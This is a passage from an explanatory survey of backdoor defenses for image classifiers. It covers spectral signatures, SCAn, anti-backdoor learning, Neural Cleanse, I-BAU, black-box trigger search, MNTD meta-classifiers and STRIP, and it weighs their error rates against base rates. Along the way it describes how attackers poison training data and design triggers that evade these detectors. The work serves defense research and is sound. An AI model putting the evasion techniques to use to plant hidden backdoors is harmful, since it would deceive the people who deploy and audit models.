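If a refusal is as harmful as an error, using no defense leads to the least total harm when a successful attack is less than about 335 times as harmful as an error. STRIP is best from there up to about 20,000 times, and retraining on many triggers is best above that. However, the researchers had to give both reconstruction methods the target class, which a real defender would not know. The ranking also depends on the trigger. For a backdoor that responds to a Post-it note on traffic signs, STRIP missed every attack, while Neural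 Cleanse, without being given the target class, lowered the attack success rate from 99.8% to 12.4% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### Why tests on clean models matter

A detector that flags every model has a true positive rate of 100%, even though it can't tell backdoored models from clean ones. Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged both the backdoored and the clean version of two traffic-sign networks. Testing only the backdoored versions would have shown two detections out of two.

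Even a low false positive rate can cause trouble when backdoors are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of models that have a backdoor, called the base rate, the share of flagged models that really have one is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. In a test where half the models are backdoored, about 95% of its alarms are correct. In a collection where 1% are backdoored, only about 15% are. The detector is exactly the same in both cases. Nobody knows the true base rate for models that people download, but a test set that is half backdoored almost certainly overstates it.

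Measuring a low false positive rate also takes many clean models. If a detector flags none of 20 clean models, its true false positive rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Getting that limit below 1% requires 299 clean models with no false alarms. A filter's false positive rate is simpler to measure, because clean images are far easier to obtain than clean models.

Detectors of poisoned training samples need the same kind of test. Gao and colleagues noted in 2020 that most studies of such detectors did not report false positives on unpoisoned datasets. Every image flagged in such a dataset is a false alarm, so precision is zero however good the detector is. The useful measure is the number of clean images the trainer would discard.

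The base rate of triggered inputs is even harder to know because the attacker controls it. In the million-input example, an attacker who sent 100,000 triggered inputs would raise the filter's precision from 0.2% to 68%, but 5,000 of those attacks would succeed.

### Blind removal, or detection first

Achieving one aim can help with another. A reconstructed trigger can help the defender detect a backdoor, for example if the trigger for one class is much smaller than those for the others. It can also help the defender, who can retrain the model to ignore the trigger, remove the backdoor.

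An error in reconstructing the trigger carries over into the repair. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 black-and-white trigger. After retraining on a single reconstructed trigger, the real trigger still worked about 50% of the time in the worst case. Retraining on many triggers drawn from a modeled distribution lowered the worst case to 9.1%, but the defender must know the trigger's size and shape to use this method.

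A defender can also skip detection and repair every model, as fine-pruning does. Gao and colleagues call this blind removal. It doesn't depend on a detector finding the backdoor, but it alters clean models too, and most models are probably clean. Abad and colleagues ran their defenses on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, and average clean accuracy ranged from 82.4% for one defense to 3.6% for another. Not all of these defenses are blind repairs, but the range shows how much a defense can damage a clean model.

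Suppose an organization downloads 1,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor, and has a repair that lowers clean accuracy by two points and the attack success rate to 5%. If it repairs every model, it weakens all ten backdoors, but the 990 clean models also lose two points of accuracy. If it first uses the detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, it repairs nine backdoored models and about 50 clean ones. About 940 clean models keep their full accuracy, but one backdoor still works every time. Repairing every model is better unless the organization can tolerate one working backdoor.

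Detection also gives the defender a third option, which is to discard the flagged models and get others. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance, and they warn that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. If replacements are easy to find, discarding about 50 good models may be better than trusting nine repaired ones.

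## What can a defender do with the poisoned training data?

The trainer has every poisoned sample but doesn't know which ones they are. This is true of a company that trains its own models on outside data and of a cloud service that trains models on its customers' data. The trainer can use two regularities. Poisoned samples share a trigger, so a network trained on them tends to process them alike, and the trigger is usually easier to learn than the ordinary features of a class.

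### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the first regularity. A network computes its answer in layers, and the output of a late layer is a list of numbers called the image's representation. If the images labeled "airplane" include some stamped frogs, the network recognizes the airplanes by their shape and the frogs by the trigger, so the representations should form two groups. The method searches each class for a second group:

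1. Train a network on the whole training set, including the poisoned samples.
2. For each class, compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of every image with that label, and their average $\hat{R}$.
3. Subtract the average from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
4. Find the leading right singular vector $v$ of $M$, which is the direction in which the representations vary most.
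5. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\bigr)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Discard the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The direction in step 4 is useful because the poisoned group itself adds variation. Let $q$ be the class poisoning rate and $\Delta$ the difference between the average representations of the two groups. The covariance matrix of the class, which describes how its representations vary in every direction, is

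$$\Sigma = (1-q)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + q\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + q(1-q)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term is variation along the line between the two groups. If it is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues proved that if $q$ is below one half and neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{q}.$$

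Some threshold on the score then misclassifies less than a fraction $q$ of each group. The two averages have to be about 4.2$\sigma$ apart at a class poisoning rate of one third, and about 11$\sigma$ apart at 5%. A smaller poisoned group has to be further from the clean group because it has less influence on the direction.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabeled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. When they added marked planes to the class "bird", the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In most runs the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was usually within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 marked planes stayed in the data, but the attack success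 rate was only 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the clean network. The method failed on raw pixels, where images of one class differ too much for the mark to stand out. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### How many images to discard

In step 6, the trainer must decide how many images to discard. Tran and colleagues have the trainer assume an upper bound $B$ on the number of poisoned samples and discard $1.5B$ images from every class, because the method doesn't identify the target class. They knew how many images they had planted in their experiments, but a real trainer would not.

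In the running example, 2,500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, and all of them are among the 7,500 labeled "airplane". The table assumes perfect scores, which rank every poisoned image above every clean one.

| Assumed bound | Discarded from each class | Poisoned images kept | Images kept in each other class | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 750 | 1,750 | about 3,972 | 42,500 |
| 1,500 | 2,250 | 250 | about 2,472 | 27,500 |
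| 2,500 | 3,750 | 0 | about 972 | 12,500 |

A bound of 1,500 leaves 250 poisoned images, which is still more than enough for the BadNets attack. The correct bound removes all the poisoned images but also discards three quarters of the data. The method discards much less data at low poisoning rates. With 250 poisoned images and a correct bound, the trainer discards 3,750 images, or about 7.5% of the set. A trainer who suspects the airplane class because of its size could also discard images from that class alone and keep 46,250 images.

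A high class poisoning rate causes another problem, because it moves the average in step 2 toward the poisoned group. At a rate of one third, the center of the poisoned group is twice as far from the overall average as the center of the clean group, so its score is four times as high. At one half, as in the clean-label version of the example, both centers are equally far from the average and the scores can't separate the groups. Above one half, the clean images get higher scores, so the trainer would discard them first.

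### When the two groups overlap

Spectral signatures work only if clean and poisoned images have separable representations, which depends partly on the trainer's choice of network. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) tested the method with the target class known and 1,000 images discarded, about twice the number of poisoned ones. For one faint backdoor pattern, the method removed 98.2% of the poisoned images with a wide network but only 29.6% with a narrower network trained on the same data.

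The attacker can also choose a trigger that makes the poisoned and clean groups overlap. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies triggers that work only on images from certain classes. An ordinary trigger dominates the representation, whatever else is in the image. If the trigger works only on some classes, the network has to combine it with the features of the object, so the representations of poisoned images end up much closer to those of clean ones. The researchers tested activation clustering, which sorts each class's representations into two clusters, on traffic-sign networks with such backdoors. To catch 95% of the target classes, it had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes. The paper also calls spectral signatures ineffective against these backdoors but gives no figures.

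Their own method, SCAn, handles the overlap by using clean held-out data. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + e$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the same for every image of class $t$, and $e$ covers variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class, and estimates the distribution from the clean images. For each class, it then compares how well one group and two groups with different centers fit the representations, and flags the class if using two groups improves the fit far more than it does in the other classes. The estimate of how widely a normal class spreads helps SCAn detect two groups that overlap too much for ordinary clustering to separate. On the same traffic-sign task, SCAn caught 95% of the target classes and flagged 0.15% of the clean ones.

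Tang and colleagues mostly tested SCAn with a clean set 10% the size of the dataset, but 0.3% was still enough, which would be 150 images for a dataset as large as CIFAR-10. SCAn also worked when up to 17% of the clean set's images in each class were poisoned. In the running example, a random sample of the suspect data would exceed that limit for the class "airplane". Instead of sampling at random, methods such as Meta-Sift try to select a clean subset of the suspect data.

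SCAn needs the data and the model's representations but no control over training, so an outside auditor could run it. It may fail if some classes vary in ways that others don't, or if the attacker targets many classes at once, because a poisoned class no longer looks unusual. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss target classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. It also needs enough poisoned samples to recognize a second group. When it checked incoming images one at a time, it needed an estimated 50 triggered images to become reliable.

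### Searching for the trigger without clean data

Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender controls training but has no clean images for reference. Their method reconstructs the trigger from the poisoned data and then uses it to find the poisoned images.

A defender can remove a faint trigger by subtracting it if the attacker added it to the image's pixel values. If the attacker turned a clean image $\tilde{x}$ into $x = \tilde{x} + v$, then subtracting $v$ restores the original, apart from small errors where a pixel reached its highest or lowest value. If the original showed a frog, a network trained on the poisoned data should then recognize the frog again. Subtracting $v$ from an image of a real airplane should not change the network's prediction.

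The defender trains a network on all the data, then runs a gradient search for every ordered pair of classes (90 pairs for CIFAR-10). Each search builds up a pattern until adding it to images of the first class makes the network classify 95% of them as the second. The search also favors patterns that change the network's answer when subtracted from images of the second class. For most pairs the pattern has to be large, so an unusually small one points to a backdoor, and the defender uses a statistical test to decide whether it is small enough to raise an alarm. The defender then subtracts the pattern from every image in the suspected target class, discards those that the network now puts in another class, and retrains.

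Xiang and colleagues tested this method on 18 attacks, with two networks each. It detected all 36 backdoors and identified the right target class every time, with one false alarm among 12 networks trained on clean data. It caught 83% to 100% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was at most 4.9%. The defender doesn't have to guess the number of poisoned images, and the method removes clean images only from the target class (at most about 21% of that class's clean images).

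This defense makes a narrow assumption, that the trigger is a single pattern added to every poisoned image. Sunglasses replace the pixels of a face instead of adding to them, so subtracting a pattern can't restore the face, and the researchers exclude visible objects like this. If the trigger differs from image to image, there is no single pattern to subtract. A defender has to assume something about the attack, because researchers have proved that it is otherwise impossible to distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of the data.

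### Anti-backdoor learning

The methods described so far try to find and discard the poisoned samples before the final training, so they have to find nearly all of them. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) changes the training itself and needs to find only a few.

It uses the second regularity, that triggers are easy to learn. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 10%. The average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in every case, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). However, the loss fell slowly on some poisoned images, and many clean images also reach a low loss if training goes on long enough. Simply picking the images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs gave a set in which only 26% were poisoned.

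To widen the gap, the first stage of training replaces each image's loss $\ell$ with

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above the threshold $\gamma$, but below $\gamma$ the sign of the loss term flips and training raises the loss again. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%, so its confidence on clean images can't rise far beyond that. The loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it drops below the threshold anyway. After 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. In the BadNets test, all 500 were poisoned.

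The network has learned the backdoor by then. It trains for another 60 epochs on all the data to regain accuracy, and in the last 20 epochs it minimizes

$$\text{average loss on the other images} \;-\; \text{average loss on the isolated images}.$$

The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the labels of the isolated images. Since these images have little in common except the trigger and the target label, the network stops associating the trigger with that label.

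The researchers isolated 500 of the experiment's 5,000 poisoned images and no clean ones, so precision was 100% but recall was 10%. When they discarded those 500 images and trained a new network on the rest, the attack success rate was still 100%. When they used the images for unlearning instead, it was 3.0%, and clean accuracy was 86.1%, slightly higher than the undefended network's 85.4%. Even when they isolated 20% of the data, discarding it and retraining left an attack success rate of 11.2%. Filtering needs high recall, while unlearning can work with a small sample if nearly all the images in it are poisoned.

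The method is weaker when the trigger is harder to learn or resembles natural features. The attack success rate was still 16.2% for a pattern blended into the whole image, 18.5% for triggers that vary between images, and 29.8% for an attack that combines ordinary features. When 70% of the data was poisoned, the 500 isolated images were too few, and the blended and varying triggers still worked more than 60% of the time. If only 75 images were poisoned, at least 425 of the 500 would be clean, and the network would unlearn those too.

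The same thing happens if the data was clean, which matters because the trainer doesn't know whether there has been an attack. Li, Koren and colleagues report that with clean CIFAR-10 training data, their method lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. A later test by other researchers, with the same type of network, found a drop from 91.2% to 70.4%. The two results are too far apart for a trainer to assume that the method is harmless on clean data.

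### A shortcut to throw away

The later test, in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), assumes a defender who also controls the training, has no extra data and doesn't know whether the training set is poisoned. The method gives the backdoor a separate place to form, rather than isolating samples.

Before training, the defender adds a small second branch, a shortcut that runs from the input to the final classifier alongside the main network. For a 16-layer network, the shortcut has only two convolutional blocks. Because it is simple, it learns triggers quickly but ordinary objects poorly. During training, the model's output is a weighted average of the two branches. After training, the defender keeps only the main network.

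The shortcut alone doesn't keep the backdoor out of the main network, which would eventually learn the trigger too. Four additional loss terms therefore push the branches toward different features and different predictions, and keep the shortcut learning in the same direction as in the previous epoch. The main network also gets more weight on images the shortcut is already confident about, so that it can learn the easy clean images that the shortcut learned first. In a test with five attacks, the average attack success rate was 0.5% with all four loss terms, 91% with none, and at least 30% when any one was missing.

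Zhu and colleagues compared their method with ten others on ten attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. They report attack success rates of about 1% or less. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.4%, compared with 89.8% for undefended networks. On unpoisoned data, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.4%. Training took 1,332 seconds instead of 1,052.

Five of the ten competing defenses needed additional or trusted images, amounting to 0.2% to 10% of the training data (100 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10). The one that used 10% came closest to the researchers' method on attack success, with an average of 1.2% on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy on unpoisoned data was only 82.6%. In this comparison, having clean images did not guarantee a better result. However, the researchers were evaluating their own method, and defenses tend to look best when their developers run the tests.

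Like anti-backdoor learning, the method assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than the real features of a class. Zhu and colleagues tried to break this assumption with an adaptive attacker who knew the defense and designed triggers that were hard for a stand-in network to learn. The attack success rate was 99.99% without the defense and 0% with it, apparently because the triggers did not stay hard to learn when the defender trained a new network from scratch. The attacker could not interfere with this training. The researchers expect that triggers with more complex meaning could be too hard for the shortcut to capture, and the main network might then learn them instead.

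### Why a downloader can't use these methods

A downloader has the model's weights, so they can compute representations as well as the trainer can. But none of the downloader's clean images contains the trigger, so spectral signatures and SCAn have no second group to find. The downloader also can't observe the fast drop in loss, because someone else ran the training, and can't add a shortcut, because it has to be in place before training begins. Without the training data, they can't retrain on a filtered version of it either.

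Unlearning is an exception because it needs only some images with the trigger, which don't have to come from the training set. Li, Koren and colleagues tried this on a finished model with 500 clean images. They reconstructed trigger patterns with Neural Cleanse, then had the model unlearn the link between those patterns and the target class. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.1% for BadNets, and to between 1.2% and 5.3% for three other attacks. A downloader can therefore use unlearning too, but first has to reconstruct the trigger, which the trainer already has somewhere in the data.

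## What can a defender do with only a finished model?

Neither the downloader nor the customer has the training data or an image with the trigger. The downloader can use gradients to search for a trigger, and can change the weights to remove a backdoor. The customer has to search by trial and error, and can only refuse suspicious inputs or stop using the model.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. To make a clean model label every image "airplane", one usually has to change a large part of each image. If the model has a backdoor for that class, changing the few pixels the trigger covers is enough. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to it, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

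The change consists of a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, as in the BadNets attack. For each class $c$, the defender uses gradients to solve

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \ell\bigl(c,\; f(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m)\bigr) \;+\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term is low when the model puts the changed images in class $c$, and the second is low when the mask is small. The defender adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, because a gradient search needs quantities that can change gradually.

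The defender then has one mask size $s_c$ for each class and has to decide whether the smallest is abnormal. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}_c\,\bigl|s_c-\text{median}(s)\bigr| \qquad\qquad \text{anomaly index of } c = \frac{\bigl|s_c-\text{median}(s)\bigr|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}$$

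The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. The defender flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

For example, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 network and got masks of these sizes for the ten classes:

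$$37.8,\quad 20.5,\quad 30.1,\quad 36.3,\quad 34.9,\quad 34.7,\quad 37.8,\quad 44.8,\quad 38.2,\quad 31.1$$

The median is 35.6 and the MAD is 2.38. The second class has an anomaly index of about 4.3, and the next smallest mask has an index of 1.6, so the defender would report a backdoor in the second class. But the researchers had trained this network on clean data, so the alarm was false. The mask for the second class was faint and covered a large region, unlike the patch of an ordinary backdoor.

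A threshold of 2 should produce some false alarms. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, each class of a clean model would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, and about 21% of clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class. Dong and colleagues found 8 false alarms among 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks, or 16%. They found none among 43 clean traffic-sign networks with 43 classes each, although the normal distribution would predict a higher rate for models with more classes. A defender therefore has to measure the threshold's error rate separately for each task.

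In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that classified digits, traffic signs or faces, along with a clean version of each. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. However, in a backdoored face model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that the attacker had not targeted.

The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. For the four models with BadNets backdoors, they appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. For two models whose attackers designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, they appeared elsewhere and were about one-sixth and one-eleventh the size of the real ones.

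The search takes longer with more classes. It took 14.6 seconds per class for the model with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. The researchers cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early and finishing the search mainly for the 100 classes with the smallest masks. A full search of their largest models could take 17 days.

### What the search takes for granted

Neural Cleanse relies on the attacker using a small, fixed trigger and targeting only a few classes. Wang and colleagues measured how large a trigger it can detect. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a white square larger than 14 by 14 (about 19% of the image) no longer produced an unusually small mask. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for a face recognition model with 1,283 people. Models with more classes tend to need larger changes to move an input into a clean class, so even a large trigger can be unusually small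 by comparison.

Small masks stand out less when the attacker targets more classes. On traffic signs, detection became unreliable with more than 8 target classes out of 43, and on digits it worked with at most 3 out of 10. The search still found a small mask for every target class, but these masks shifted the median used in the outlier test. A defender who expects this can skip the test and retrain the model on all the reconstructed triggers. With all 43 classes targeted, this lowered the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

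A trigger may also work only on images from one class. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 1,806 searches for 43 classes instead of 43. This worked in a test on a digit model with a single such backdoor.

The method also requires clean images, and it depends on them actually being free of poison. In the main experiments, the researchers searched with the models' clean training images, which a downloader wouldn't have, but they report similar results with test images.

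Later attacks have exploited these assumptions. Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers evaded Neural Cleanse because no single small pattern activates the backdoor on every image. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that can make the model assign an input to any class the attacker chooses, and it evaded Neural Cleanse on every dataset tested. In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), the anomaly index stayed below 2 on three datasets, and on two of them it was almost the same as for a clean model. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), a backdoor built into the network's architecture also escaped detection. All four papers propose new attacks, so they show that an attacker can evade Neural Cleanse but don't measure how often it misses an ordinary backdoor.

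Neural Cleanse's results conflict even for ordinary patches. Dong and colleagues trained 150 CIFAR-10 networks with patches of up to 3 by 3 pixels, and Neural Cleanse missed only two. For the 3-by-3 patches, the mask it found for the target class had an average size of only 2.3, although the trigger covered nine pixels. But *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.54 for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 networks with patches, barely better than chance.

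One possible reason is that the networks differed in accuracy. Dong and colleagues' networks classified about 88% of clean images correctly, compared with 61% for Xu and colleagues' networks. A weak classifier may be easy to push into any class, which would make all its masks small. Neither group tested this explanation. Despite these doubts, Neural Cleanse is still a standard test for new attacks, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which plants backdoors in pretrained image models.

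### Removing the backdoor

Wang and colleagues trained models to ignore a reconstructed trigger. They usually took clean images amounting to 10% of the training set, stamped the trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained the model on all of these images for one epoch. The real trigger's attack success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

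When they repeated this without stamping any images, the four BadNets backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time. Training on clean images changes a weight only if that weight affects the loss on those images, so it tends to have little effect on a neuron that responds to the trigger and almost never to anything else.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) first removes the neurons that clean images activate least, then fine-tunes the model. An attacker who expects the pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that clean images also activate. Pruning would miss those neurons, but fine-tuning can change them because clean images activate them.

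In the original tests, fine-pruning removed the effect of most backdoors that had a target class, including those designed to survive pruning. It was less effective on a traffic-sign backdoor that could succeed by causing any wrong answer. That backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

Fine-pruning did worse in later tests. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly reduced accuracy on their traffic-sign model. When Nguyen and Tran pruned networks backdoored with input-specific triggers, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate, so no amount of pruning removed the backdoor while keeping the classifier usable. Fine-pruning also barely weakened the sunglasses backdoor that Veldanda and Garg tested.

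Newer methods try to choose more carefully which neurons to remove. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes several that learn a mask over the network's filters (groups of weights that detect one feature). One looks for the disturbance to the network that causes the most errors on clean images, on the theory that this disturbance affects the backdoor's components. It then learns which filters to remove so that the network tolerates the disturbance. Another makes the network forget its ordinary task, then uses the resulting network to find the filters that serve the backdoor. Some of these methods have several settings to balance, and values that work for every architecture are hard to find.

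I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), combines the trigger search and the retraining in one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are clean images and their correct labels, and $\delta$ is a change of limited size that the defender adds to every image. The inner step finds the $\delta$ that causes the most errors, which serves as a simulated trigger. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite that trigger. The defender alternates between the two steps, searching each round for any remaining weakness. The "implicit hypergradient" in the title accounts for how the worst $\delta$ shifts as the weights change.

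Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU doesn't have to search each class separately or decide whether a mask is abnormally small. Its developers report that it was the only defense in their comparison that worked on all eleven attacks they tested. It remained effective with only 100 clean images, and our downloader has 2,500. For backdoors with one trigger and one target class, it took 7.35 seconds on average. However, I-BAU searches for a single change shared by all images, so it fits input-specific triggers less naturally than it fits a patch.

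### Searching for a trigger by queries

The customer can set up the same optimization problem as Neural Cleanse but can't compute its gradients. B3D, a method by Dong and colleagues, estimates those gradients from the model's outputs. It needs a score for every class so that the customer can compute the loss of any trigger they try.

Rather than adjusting a single mask, B3D adjusts the probability that each pixel belongs to the mask. Let $q$ be the list of these probabilities. In each step, the customer:

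1. draws $k$ random masks $m_1,\dots,m_k$ according to $q$;
2. applies each mask with the current pattern to a batch of clean images, queries the model and computes the loss $F(m_j)$, which includes the penalty for size;
3. estimates the gradient as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} F(m_j)\cdot 2\,(m_j-q);$$

4. changes the probabilities in the direction that lowers the loss.

The probability for a pixel rises if masks that include it tend to have a lower loss than masks that leave it out. The customer improves the pattern in a similar way, by adding random noise to it $k$ times. After repeating the search for every class, they look for an abnormally small mask.

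Dong and colleagues set $k$ to 50, so each step requires 100 measurements of the loss, and each measurement takes one query per image in the batch. They don't give a total number of queries, but with batches of 32 images and 500 steps per class, a ten-class model would need 16 million. A company testing its own product could run that many, but a customer who pays for each query might not be able to afford them, and the provider would probably notice.

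On CIFAR-10, B3D correctly classified 97.5% of 200 networks as clean or backdoored, compared with 95.0% for Neural Cleanse. Both scored 100% on traffic signs and 96% on a ten-class selection of larger photographs. B3D's slight advantage on CIFAR-10 is surprising because it has less access to the model. Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage to B3D drawing masks made only of 0s and 1s, which makes it less likely to settle on the faint, widespread masks that cause false alarms. B3D wrongly flagged 2 of the 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks, while Neural Cleanse flagged 8.

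These searches used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The researchers also tried 1,000 synthetic images. They made each one by starting from random noise and changing it until the model assigned it to a chosen class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was again 97.5%. Starting from noise did not work for the larger photographs, so they needed images from a separate generator.

Later methods need less data. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) assumes a defender with about 30 clean images or fewer. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate, keeps those that help, and occasionally accepts one that doesn't to avoid getting stuck. The paper reports better results than earlier detectors, including some with more access, across eight attacks and five datasets. However, researchers have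 proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by querying the model.

### Judging a model by ten answers

Xu and colleagues' MNTD does not search for a trigger. It needs only ten queries to the suspect model, but the defender must first train thousands of other models.

The defender uses a small clean dataset to train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models. The backdoors vary randomly in pattern, position, transparency, target class and poisoning rate, because the defender doesn't know what the attacker chose. The defender then sends the same ten inputs to every shadow model. For a ten-class task, each model returns ten scores per input, or 100 numbers in all. The defender trains a small neural network, the meta-classifier, to detect from these numbers whether a model has a backdoor.

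The ten inputs begin as random noise, and the defender improves them along with the meta-classifier:

$$\min_{\phi,\;x_1,\dots,x_{10}}\;\sum_{i} L\bigl(\text{META}_\phi\bigl(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_{10})\bigr),\;b_i\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the meta-classifier's weights, $f_i$ is a shadow model, and $b_i$ is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if not. The loss $L$ is the cross entropy. This step needs gradients only from the shadow models, which the defender owns. The defender needs only the suspect model's outputs on the ten finished queries.

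For digit recognition, the preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card, at 12 seconds per shadow model. Checking a suspect model then took less than three milliseconds. The method suits a website that checks many models for the same task, but not someone with a single model to check. If each shadow model took ten minutes to train, the preparation would take about four weeks.

MNTD's average area under the ROC curve was above 0.97 across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, and 0.92 for patches on CIFAR-10. MNTD also detected kinds of attack that the shadow models did not include, such as one that shifts every triggered image to the next class. Neural Cleanse did little better than chance on that attack because no class stands out as the target.

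The defender had only 2% as much data as the full training set, so the CIFAR-10 shadow models classified only 39% of images correctly. The attacker's models were also weak, at 61%. Strong results on such networks may not hold for the far more accurate ones people use. Xu and colleagues tested unfamiliar architectures on a two-class task, cats and dogs, and got areas between 0.81 and 0.90. When Qiu and colleagues later changed the architecture and training time, the area fell to 0.13.

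An attacker who knows the meta-classifier and the ten inputs can add the meta-classifier's output to the loss and train a backdoored model that always passes. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues give the meta-classifier secret random weights and optimize only the inputs. The attacker can then train only against their own meta-classifier. Under this attack, the detector's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 and averaged about 0.89.

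### Blending incoming images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with several clean images in turn. If someone blends a handwritten 8 with a 5, then a 3, then a 0, a normal model's answers should vary. If the 8 carries a trigger for the class 7, a backdoored model may answer 7 every time. In one demonstration, the researchers blended a triggered digit with 1,000 others, and the answer never changed.

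They measure this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its scores over many classes and low when it is certain. For $N$ blends and $M$ classes, with $y_{n,i}$ for the score of class $i$ on blend $n$, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, if the model is certain about every blend, to 3.32, if the model gives every class the same score. The defender rejects an image whose entropy falls below a threshold. To set the false alarm rate to 1%, a defender with 2,500 clean images can compute the entropy of each and put the threshold just above the 25th lowest value.

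STRIP can catch the large triggers that Neural Cleanse misses, because it doesn't require the trigger to be small. It does require the trigger to work on any image and to survive blending. In the original experiments on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall at a false alarm rate of 1%. In some settings on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it had no misses or false alarms.

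When Dong and colleagues tested STRIP on their own backdoored networks, its area under the ROC curve was 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.71 on larger photographs and 0.49 on traffic signs, which is no better than chance. Trigger size alone can't explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, because both sets of networks had triggers of the same sizes, though a very small trigger might fade when blended. Ali and colleagues also deliberately defeated STRIP by training the model to make less confident predictions on triggered images.

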